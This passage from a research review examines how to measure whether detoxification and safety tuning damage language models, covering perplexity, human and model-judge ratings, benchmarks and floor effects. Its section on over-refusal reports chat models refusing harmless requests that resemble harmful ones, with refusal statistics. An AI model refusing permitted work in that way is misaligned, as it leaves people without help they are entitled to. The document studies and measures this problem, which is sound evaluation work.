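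Yi and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can't fully capture fluency and that human evaluation is more reliable. Their result against SDVTR is evidence against ranking methods by perplexity, as were the ratings Kwak and colleagues collected for ADLM. But the students' instructions defined the more fluent text as the one that was more cohesive and easier to follow, and FGDILP's text was less varied than SDVTR's (a Dist-2 of 0.74 against 0.83), so the students may have rewarded plain writing. None of the three comparisons included the unaltered GPT-2 Large, whose perplexity was 12.98, so they can't show how much FGDILP reduced fluency.

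### Correlations with human ratings

Perplexity agrees better with human raters in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), which covers systems that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones, or the reverse. The study compared GPT-2's perplexity with human fluency ratings, both across the averages of eight systems and across 320 individual sentences.

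| Direction | Eight systems (Pearson's r) | 320 sentences (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Formal to informal | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Kendall's τ is the share of sentence pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means the measures order 76% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.35 means 68%. Guessing would give 50%. The study suggests that the weaker result may arise because good informal sentences, unlike good formal ones, need not be fluent, and because people differ in how they perceive informal sentences.

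The correlation of 0.96 is strong evidence that perplexity can rank systems on this task, but the correlation of 0.65 is not, because with eight systems its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

Rewriting also suits perplexity because all the systems must express the same message, as in Hu and colleagues' matched pairs. In detoxification, the message changes. Yang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.41, for individual sentences.

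Averaging explains why the correlations for whole systems are higher. An unusual surname raises the perplexity of one sentence but hardly affects the average of thousands. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of one model's outputs in the same direction. If safe replies to toxic prompts systematically get higher perplexity, a larger sample makes the average more precise but leaves that error in place.

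### What raters can and cannot detect

In a pairwise comparison, raters see two continuations of the same prompt, so they can notice small differences and don't need to agree on what a score of "4" means. But their choices don't show how good either text is. If the base and tuned models both write badly, raters may call them equal, and a slightly clumsier text loses just as a garbled one does.

Ratings on a scale measure quality in absolute terms, and they work for a single model. But raters use scales differently, and good text can easily score near the maximum on a short scale. In *CausalDetox*, two raters gave LLaMA-3-8B an average fluency of 1.89 out of 2 before any intervention, which left little room to measure improvement.

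Raters judging 20-token continuations also miss much of what perplexity fails to detect, such as wrong dates, loss of arithmetic ability, and a model giving the same bland reply to hundreds of prompts.

Rare failures are easy to miss too. If tuning garbles 1% of outputs, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing no garbled outputs, and a sample of 240 still has a 9% chance. The 250,000 continuations in the DExperts protocol would contain about 2,500. Perplexity is a poor measure of quality, but it can help find these failures. People can read the outputs with the highest and lowest scores in the full set, where garbled text and loops are most likely.

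Researchers usually report how often raters agree, but raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are the same. The two raters in *CausalDetox* agreed on fluency 91% of the time. Suppose each of them gave a 2 to 88% of outputs, a 1 to 6% and a 0 to 6%, which would produce averages close to the reported ones. They would then agree on 78% of outputs even if they assigned the scores at random. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

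$$\kappa=\frac{0.91-0.78}{1-0.78}\approx 0.59$$

That is moderate agreement, and less impressive than 91%.

Liu and colleagues used crowd workers as raters, Yi and colleagues used students, and *CausalDetox* used two of its own authors, who did not know which system had written each text. Authors know what to look for, but they may recognise their own method's style. Crowd workers have no stake in the result, though some may rate texts without reading them.

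Careless answers make two systems look more alike. If a quarter of the answers are random clicks, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.5, and the number of pairs needed to detect it nearly doubles. Careless raters therefore help researchers who hope to show that two systems are equally fluent. Researchers can guard against this by including pairs with a known answer, such as a normal sentence and the same sentence with its words shuffled.

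### How many pairs does a study need?

Suppose raters prefer the base model's text in 30% of pairs and the tuned model's in 20%, and call the rest equal. Combine the raters' answers into one verdict per pair, and count 1 for the base model, −1 for the tuned model and 0 for a tie. The average is $\delta = 0.10$ and the variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.30 + 0.20 - 0.10^2 = 0.49$. The number of pairs needed is

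$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.49}{0.01}\approx 384$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap. Detecting a 5-point gap would require roughly four times the sample, about 1,560.

A 5-point gap is large enough to matter. It is about what we would see if tuning visibly spoiled one output in 20 and left the rest as good as before.

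Liu and colleagues had 240 pairs for the comparison with GPT-2. Under the same assumptions, a study of that size would miss a 10-point gap about 40% of the time. If its raters split evenly, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 points in each direction. The result rules out a large loss of fluency but not a modest one. For Yi and colleagues, the margin for each comparison would be 11 to 20 points, depending on how much three texts for the same prompt count as separate evidence.

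A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two models were equal. With few pairs, almost no result would be surprising, so a study can find no significant difference even when the models differ. If that finding were taken to mean the models are equal, the smallest studies would produce the most reassuring results.

To show that a tuned model is no worse, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, say 5 points. They then conclude that the model is acceptable only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit. If the models are equally fluent, this takes about 1,570 pairs for an 80% chance of success. Detoxification papers usually collect far too few human ratings for that.

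Cost is only part of the difficulty of using human raters. Three raters spending 45 seconds each on 384 pairs would take about 14 hours in total, which would cost roughly $115 at the $7 to $9 an hour that Liu and colleagues aimed to pay their workers. Repeating this in the 17 languages of Li and colleagues' experiment would cost about $2,000, or four times as much to detect a 5-point gap. Those sums are small next to the cost of training a model. Finding enough careful native speakers of every language is harder, as is writing instructions that mean the same thing in each.

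Reading the outputs can also distress raters. *CausalDetox* warned its raters about hate speech and told them to take a break if they felt uncomfortable, but not to skip any output. Base models produce the most toxic text, but a fair comparison needs their outputs too. To test fluency, researchers can limit the exposure by using non-toxic prompts, as Liu and colleagues did, although this won't show how the tuned model writes after a toxic prompt.

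### GPT-4o-mini beside perplexity

A language model can rate thousands of texts cheaply and without exposing people to harmful content. In *CausalDetox*, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated outputs from 0 (gibberish) to 2 (fluent, coherent and well formed). The human raters used a similar scale to judge LLaMA-3-8B's outputs for 60 prompts, comparing the unaltered model with the paper's own method and an older one called inference-time intervention (ITI). Both methods shift the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, but they choose those heads differently.

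The human sample drew equally on three datasets, so the other two columns below are averages over the same datasets.

| LLaMA-3-8B | Human fluency | GPT-4o-mini fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.89 | 1.46 | 14.1 |
| ITI | 1.75 | 1.34 | 17.3 |
| *CausalDetox* method | 1.79 | 1.46 | 14.5 |

All three measures rank ITI last. GPT-4o-mini deducted much more than the human raters did, 0.54 points versus 0.11 for the unaltered model, so its scores can't replace human scores on the same scale. Its scores also showed no difference between the unaltered model and the paper's method, while the human raters scored the paper's method 0.10 points lower. With only 60 outputs per system, that difference is too small to be certain.

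The paper's average human toxicity ratings of 0.240, 0.203 and 0.184 can't come from two people each rating 60 outputs as 0 or 1, because those averages would be multiples of 1/120. The fluency averages do fit that design. Perhaps some toxicity ratings were missing.

The paper describes fluency under its method as preserved or slightly better across four models and three datasets. The average fluency score from GPT-4o-mini rose in three of the 12 model-dataset pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in seven, by up to 0.22. Perplexity rose in all 12, by between 0.1% and 16%. Most of the changes in fluency were within the variation between the two halves of the data. For example, LLaMA-3-8B's score on one dataset rose from 1.50 to 1.74, with reported spreads of 0.36 and 0.26.

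The judge's fluency scores tracked perplexity most closely when only the strength of the intervention changed. The paper lists six settings for the model Vicuna-7B on one dataset, with perplexities from 13.90 to 20.87 and fluency scores from 1.78 to 1.58. The six settings fall in the same order on both measures.

Other results in the paper diverge widely. On the dataset ToxiGen:

- ITI raised Qwen-7B's perplexity by only 3%, from 9.53 to 9.82, while the judge's fluency score dropped from 1.58 to 1.14.
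- Switching off 36 attention heads in LLaMA-3-8B, chosen by an older selection method, raised perplexity from 13.01 to 30.53. The fluency score hardly moved, from 1.50 to 1.53.
- Two interventions on LLaMA-3-8B had nearly equal perplexities of 17.41 and 17.88, but fluency scores of 0.83 and 1.49.

Anyone relying on perplexity would have accepted the damaged Qwen model and rejected the LLaMA model whose sentences the judge still rated readable. But this is not a fair test of the usual procedure, because each model may have scored its own text. An independent scorer's results might have matched the judge's ratings more often.

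### Replacing perplexity with a judge

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, chose not to measure fluency with perplexity. They argued that perplexity can be unusually high on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, like the 1,199 they used, and so is not the best measure. They detoxified GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. They found features that respond to profanity and insults, and subtracted the corresponding directions from the activations at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5.

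Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of 250 randomly chosen continuations per setting on a scale from 0 to 2. When they steered GPT-2 Small on every token at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly all its outputs were incoherent. Steering only on inputs or tokens that activated a toxic feature did much less harm. Gemma's ratings stayed about the same at most strengths, although one setting at the highest strength produced noticeably more incoherent text.

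The setting that brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero also ruined its text. A toxicity score alone would have ranked that setting first, because gibberish is rarely toxic.

The judge's instructions address two known faults of perplexity. The judge is asked to mark down repetitive text, which often scores well on perplexity. It is also asked to ignore relevance and coherence with the wider context, so a polite continuation of a hateful prompt should not lose points for changing the subject. As a result, the rating can't detect irrelevant text, and a study that also measures relevance needs a second question.

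Goyal and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by having it rate the same 250 continuations three times. The judge ran at temperature zero, but its ratings still matched only 87.6% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the judge is fairly repeatable, but not that people would agree with it, since a consistently biased judge would also repeat its ratings. The continuations also came from a mild intervention on Gemma, so the test doesn't cover GPT-2's broken outputs.

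### Do judges inherit the bias of perplexity?

A model judge is also a language model, and it may give higher ratings to text it can easily predict. If so, replacing perplexity with a judge would reintroduce the bias toward bland text and make it harder to detect.

A model's ratings of text can differ from its perplexity on that text. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiment, the same model rated coherence sensibly, but its perplexities did not track coherence. Model ratings could still favor predictable text to a lesser degree.

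Researchers could measure it with a set of outputs that people have already rated. For output $i$, let $J_i$ be the judge's rating, $H_i$ the average human rating and $\ell_i$ the judge's own average surprise per token. They would then fit

$$J_i = a + b\,H_i + c\,\ell_i$$

If $c$ is clearly negative, the judge rates surprising text lower than people's opinions would justify. Each output needs several human raters, because with only one or two, $H_i$ is noisy, and $c$ could be negative just because surprise carries some information about quality that the noisy ratings don't capture. The test also needs a judge whose probabilities researchers can read, such as a model with public weights.

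Safety training could also bias a model judge against toxic text. A chat model trained to avoid such text might rate an insult as less fluent than an equally grammatical compliment, which would make detoxification appear to improve fluency. *CausalDetox* told its human raters that a toxic output can be fluent. Its datasets pair toxic sentences with non-toxic rewrites, so they could be used to test whether a judge rates the two versions as equally fluent when people do.

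Style may also influence a model judge. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe conversations, to check replies from Llama-2-chat-7B. It flagged 27.6% of the original model's replies and between 28.8% and 32.4% after four detoxification methods, while scores on an ordinary toxicity measure fell with all four. Human raters mostly saw little difference in toxicity between two of the methods. Yi and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard was reacting to style as well as meaning. They did not test this, and Llama Guard may instead have flagged harmful answers that contain no offensive words.

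A judge looking for grammatical errors could penalise African American English, as the scorers in the dialect study did. Goyal and colleagues instruct their judge to note "unnatural phrasing" and "grammatical errors" but don't specify which dialect's grammar to apply. A judge that reads one text at a time also can't detect that all of a model's texts are alike, a weakness that also appeared in Franca and Tong's comparison.

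Another gap is that both GPT-4o-mini studies used only English text. A judge that gives repeatable ratings in English may still miss a wrong verb ending in Hindi, and it may penalise errors less in languages it handles less well. Researchers can test this by adding the same kinds of errors to copies of good sentences in each language and measuring how far the ratings fall. If an agreement error lowered the rating by 0.8 points in English but only 0.1 in Hindi, a stable fluency score in Hindi would be weak evidence that tuning had left the model's Hindi intact.

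## What do the tuned model's own loss and task benchmarks show?

Raters and model judges assess text the tuned model has written. Researchers can also measure how well the model predicts text they have chosen, or ask it questions with known answers. Both of these tests measure capability more directly than output perplexity does, but each misses some kinds of damage.

### Predicting text that people wrote

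Fixed-text perplexity gets worse when a model favours bland output. In the earlier example with three replies, favouring the safest reply makes perplexity worse because people sometimes choose the other two.

But a test on fixed text misses faults that appear only during generation. At every step the model receives the article's words instead of its own, so a model that starts repeating itself after generating ten words may still predict the eleventh word of an article well. Perplexity on toxic text needs to be measured separately, because the training aims to raise it.

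Fixed-text perplexity may also barely change when a model starts to avoid a subject. The earlier football example assumed that the model never mentioned football at all. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, give a limit for partial avoidance, in the case of a filter that discards some of a model's outputs. Suppose the filter accepts a text $x$ with probability $a(x)$, which is never below $\varepsilon$, and accepts a share $Z$ of all texts. Then

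$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{Z}\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,p(x)$$

The total surprise of a text with $n$ tokens therefore rises by at most $-\ln\varepsilon$, or $-\ln\varepsilon/n$ per token. If a filter let through only 1% of the texts about women ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the system could write about women up to 100 times less often, yet the perplexity of a 100-token text about a woman would rise by at most 4.7%. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to fine-tuning, and that a small rise in loss doesn't rule out a large bias.

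*Projecting Out the Malice* shows how perplexity on fixed text and a model's own writing can diverge in current models. The researchers detoxified several models with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, using the same 2,000 training samples for both. They measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and the entropy of short word sequences in its output, which falls when the model repeats itself. Each table cell gives the values before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

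| Model | Wikipedia perplexity | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.60 / 10.73 / 11.28 | 5.41 / 4.87 / 5.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.67 / 9.53 / 9.92 | 5.59 / 5.20 / 5.35 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.71 / 10.88 / 10.71 | 5.44 / 4.90 / 5.28 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 15.76 / 15.86 / 15.16 | 5.40 / 5.23 / 5.21 |

Qwen3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose less after supervised tuning (1%) than after DPO (6%), but only the supervised version became noticeably more repetitive. For Qwen3-14B after supervised tuning and Gemma after DPO, perplexity improved slightly while entropy fell. Wikipedia articles have little in common with what these models write after a prompt, which may be why perplexity did not reflect the repetition.

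### Dialects and identity terms

Fixed text is most useful when researchers suspect a particular side effect and can choose texts to expose it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2 Medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They collected harmless tweets in African American English, equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English, and 1,000 harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

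The steering method PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the White-Aligned versions. When the researchers varied the strength of detoxification with GeDi, this ratio reached almost 400 at high strength.

Such extreme figures mean that GeDi gives almost no probability to some of the words in these tweets, not that it writes gibberish. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting for their main comparison. They also couldn't test output filtering this way, because a filter acts after the model has written its text and doesn't change the model's own perplexity.

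Human ratings showed the same pattern. Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 prompts, half in each dialect, with those from plain GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on the prompts in African American English, especially at staying on topic. Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data for all these methods, in which annotators too often label the dialect and identity terms as toxic.

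Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on web text from which they had removed toxic documents. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. Compared with a model trained on all the documents, the model trained on this 22% had 31% higher perplexity on Wikipedia articles, 19% higher on the web documents least likely to be toxic, and about 146% higher on the most toxic ones. Without filtering, average loss was almost the same on text about male and female actors, but filtering raised it more on text about female actors.

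Human raters found little difference between short continuations from the filtered and unfiltered models. The share that were grammatical differed by no more than 4%, and the shares that were comprehensible or consistent with the prompt by no more than 1%. But the rise in perplexity wasn't harmless. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, which made the filtered model about as good a predictor as an unfiltered one a third of its size.

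These two studies are five years old, and neither shows how much damage fine-tuning usually does today. Xu and colleagues mostly tested steering methods, and Welbl and colleagues' models were never trained on the missing text.

### When perplexity prefers the less accurate model

A change in fixed-text perplexity can also come from confidence. The first section gave an example in which the less accurate of two models had the better perplexity. Veličković and colleagues work out how far accuracy and perplexity can separate. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the base model's perplexity in a test with two possible answers, and let $c'$ be the tuned model's confidence in whichever answer it picks. The two models have equal perplexity when the tuned model's accuracy is

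$$a'=\frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

If the base model is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident, its $L$ is 0.55. If tuning raises its confidence to 80%, its accuracy can fall to about 76% before its perplexity gets worse. Accuracy can also rise while perplexity gets worse. A base model that is right half the time with 60% confidence has an $L$ of 0.71, and a tuned model with 90% confidence would need to be right 72% of the time to match that $L$.

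Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a small model trained to detect whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity was a good way to pick the best copy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

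Safety tuning can change a model's confidence as well as its knowledge. One way to separate the two is to fit a single temperature for each model on held-out text before comparing perplexities. This corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence without changing which token is most likely. If the gap between the base and tuned models then disappears, the tuning probably changed little besides confidence.

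### Benchmarks beside perplexity

Task benchmarks measure accuracy directly. Many are multiple choice, and evaluation software usually scores these without asking the model to write an answer. It computes the probability of each option after the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. If tuning made every option ten times less likely, fixed-text perplexity would rise, but the benchmark score would stay the same.

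*Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* reports Mistral-7B's scores on ten benchmarks before and after detoxification, which cut the share of toxic continuations from 33.1% to 4.3%. Eight scores changed by one percentage point or less. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, fell from 31% to 29%, and TriviaQA fell from 71% to 68%. The TriviaQA drop is more worrying because that test has thousands of questions and the model has to produce each answer from memory. Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored 51% on TriviaQA after detoxification, but the paper's table has no score for that version before detoxification.

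Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only 1%, from 7.20 to 7.27. On the study's own validation set, it rose 18% on harmless sentences, from 3.03 to 3.59, and 58% on toxic ones. Testing on Wikipedia alone would have missed these larger increases. The training objective may explain the 18% rise. It rewards the model for giving harmless paraphrases similar perplexities and toxic ones different perplexities, but nothing in it stops perplexity from rising on both kinds together.

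Lu and colleagues tested many methods on the same models, which lets us check whether different measures agree. The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B, which was also used to score output perplexity. LM-Steer changes the model's word representations, and Task Arithmetic subtracts the parameter changes that toxic training would produce.

| Method | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
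| Unchanged model | 8.56 | 0.42 | 41.74% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 7.70 | 0.24 | 36.25% |
| Ordinary GPT-2 text | 8.37 | 0.39 | 37.75% |
| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 9.04 | 0.39 | 37.30% |
| Task Arithmetic | 9.39 | 0.42 | 41.02% |
| DExperts | 9.91 | 0.39 | 39.71% |
| LM-Steer | 10.18 | 0.36 | 40.82% |
| Long safety instruction | 11.24 | 0.17 | 37.17% |
| Short safety instruction | 15.62 | 0.29 | 42.00% |

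The method that did the least damage differs across the three measures. UniDetox at the higher learning rate has the best perplexity but the worst MMLU accuracy, and it lost over 40% of its Dist-2. The short instruction has the worst perplexity and the best accuracy. Task Arithmetic kept all of its Dist-2. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between good perplexity and good accuracy is about −0.55, and for Falcon-7B it is about 0.48. With only eight methods, neither is distinguishable from zero, so these results give no reason to expect output perplexity to predict MMLU accuracy.

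Ranking the methods by MMLU alone would also be misleading, because the two with the highest accuracy hardly detoxified LLaMA2-7B. In the domains used for training, 58% of prompts had a toxic continuation both before and after Task Arithmetic, and 60% did with the short instruction. UniDetox at the higher learning rate halved the original share. A fair ranking has to compare damage at similar levels of toxicity.

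LLaMA2-7B lost 4.0 points on MMLU after training on ordinary GPT-2 text, the control described earlier, and 4.4 points after UniDetox at the lower learning rate. Most of the UniDetox loss therefore seems to come from training on a weaker model's writing. Few detoxification studies include such a control, and without one a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the safety content of the training.

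### A test near the floor

Li and colleagues tested BLOOM 7.1B after English-only DPO, using Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese versions of MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending for a passage).

| Language | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 33.68 → 33.93 | 47.37 → 47.30 | 28.03 → 28.48 |
| Russian | 27.46 → 28.14 | 32.60 → 32.84 | 27.09 → 27.59 |
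| Hindi | 29.37 → 29.79 | 36.35 → 36.46 | 27.55 → 27.50 |
| Chinese | 37.18 → 37.78 | 50.17 → 50.77 | 29.04 → 29.47 |

Ten of the 12 scores rose, and the largest change was 0.68 points. Li and colleagues reasonably describe this as little degradation. But a model can't lose much on a test it was already failing. With four options, guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy $a$ is $k+(1-k)/4$, so

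$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

For Vietnamese MMLU, $k$ is about 4%, so the score would have fallen by only three points even if tuning had erased all of BLOOM's knowledge of these subjects. Losing a quarter of that knowledge would have lowered the score by about 0.8 points, only slightly more than the changes in the table. Statisticians call this a floor effect. The same correction makes the UniDetox result look worse, because LLaMA2-7B's drop from 41.74% to 36.25% means that $k$ fell from 22% to 15%, a loss of about a third.

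HellaSwag in Vietnamese and Chinese is better evidence, because scores near 50% have plenty of room to fall. The Vietnamese score fell by 0.07 points and the Chinese score rose, so the training probably didn't harm BLOOM's ability to recognise a sensible ending in those languages. All three Russian scores were close to guessing, so their stability means little.

The choice of model limits the conclusion further. Li and colleagues had the computing power to test only one model, BLOOM 7.1B, whose output perplexity had risen least. They retrained all the parameters of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM, so BLOOM 7.1B does not represent those models either. There are also no benchmark results for Aya-23, which lost the most diversity.

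Translated benchmarks measure Hindi ability imperfectly. These were written in English, and a mistranslated question can have no right answer, which pushes scores toward chance. Much of MMLU also covers American law, history and schooling, so a low score in Hindi may reflect unfamiliar subjects more than poor Hindi. And because the model only ranks the options, it could lose the ability to write grammatical Hindi without its score falling. A test that asked the model to write answers to questions composed by native speakers would detect more.

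### Refusing harmless requests

Unlike detoxified base models, which continue a text, chat models answer requests, and their safety training usually teaches them to refuse harmful ones. Over-refusal means they also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

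The training data help explain over-refusal. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), fine-tuning on pairs of harmful questions and refusals teaches a model to associate refusal with cues in the questions, including harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the answers in such data into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. The stock refusals made models rely more on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety comparable, so at least some over-refusal is avoidable.

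*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of the time on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safety training). The model answered each prompt four times, and it refused 9% of the prompts all four times. If every answer had the same 17.5% chance of being a refusal, that would happen for about one prompt in a thousand. Roughly half of all the refusals therefore came from prompts that the model refused every time, so a user would gain little by asking those again. These figures come from a single version of the model, so they don't show how much safety tuning raised the refusal rate.

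Neither kind of perplexity can measure this loss. Wikipedia articles contain no requests to refuse, and a stock apology gets an excellent output perplexity, as an earlier example showed. Multiple-choice scoring gives the model no opportunity to refuse. Benchmarks with written answers would count a refusal as wrong, but mathematics problems rarely look dangerous enough to prompt one. Researchers need to give the model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count its refusals before and after tuning. They also need a set of harmful requests to confirm that the model still refuses those.

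### Weaker reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. They tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

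| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the scores less but left more harmful answers. SafeChain's ten-point drop on AIME24 amounts to only three of 30 problems, so the other two tests are better evidence.

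Results for two more reasoning models suggest that safety tuning lowers benchmark scores less when the training data resemble the model's own output. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by one point, or two questions. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and didn't reduce that model's harmful answers at all. Huang and colleagues suspect that the smaller drop occurred because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain answers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes up the same idea and argues for rewriting safety data to resemble the model's own output.

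DirectRefusal teaches brief reasoning as well as refusal, and the brevity alone might harm a model that needs long chains of reasoning to solve problems. Training a copy of the model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the harm comes from the safety content.

Perplexity is poor at detecting this kind of damage because small errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time solves about 61% of problems. If tuning lowers the reliability of each step to 97%, it solves only 22%. If one token in every ten determines whether a step is right, the average loss rises by about 0.002 nats per token, and perplexity by 0.2%.

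Other work reports no loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as the drop in average performance on reasoning tasks, or zero if performance stays the same or improves. Their method trains on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step it computes $g_s$ and $g_r$, the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses, which determine how each kind of training would change the parameters. If the two conflict, meaning that $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

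$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

To a first approximation, the corrected safety update can't worsen performance on the reasoning tasks used in training. Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, without a loss of general reasoning. Part of the benefit may come from extra training on reasoning tasks, which ordinary safety tuning doesn't include. Their definition also averages across tasks, so a gain in coding could hide a loss in mathematics.

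Researchers disagree about whether such losses are inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable and notes that earlier remedies still left a slight drop. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but doesn't justify assuming a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* is more convincing, because the size of the loss varied widely with the training data in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and Sun and colleagues report avoiding it.

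### Which measure can detect which loss?

The entries below assume a large enough sample and a comparison with the base model. Perplexity on fixed text means perplexity on harmless text.

| Measure | Broken text | Blandness | Lost knowledge | Weaker reasoning | Over-refusal | Harm to a dialect or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | Garbled text, but loops can improve it | No, blandness improves it | No | No | No, stock refusals score well | Unreliable, since losing a dialect can improve it |
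| Diversity scores | Loops only | Repeated wording, but not repeated meaning | No | No | Only if refusals share their wording | No |
| Human or model ratings | Yes | Only if raters see many outputs together | Only errors that raters notice | Only if raters check the steps | Only with harmless requests | Yes, if the rater knows the variety well |
| Fixed-text perplexity | Partly, since the model writes nothing | Partly | Partly, mixed with confidence | Hardly | No | Yes, with text in that variety |
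| Multiple-choice benchmarks | No | No | Yes, if scores start well above guessing | Partly | No | Partly, with good tests in that language |
| Benchmarks with written answers | Severe cases | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, with questions in that variety |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Only if someone also checks the answers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, for refusals, with requests in that variety |
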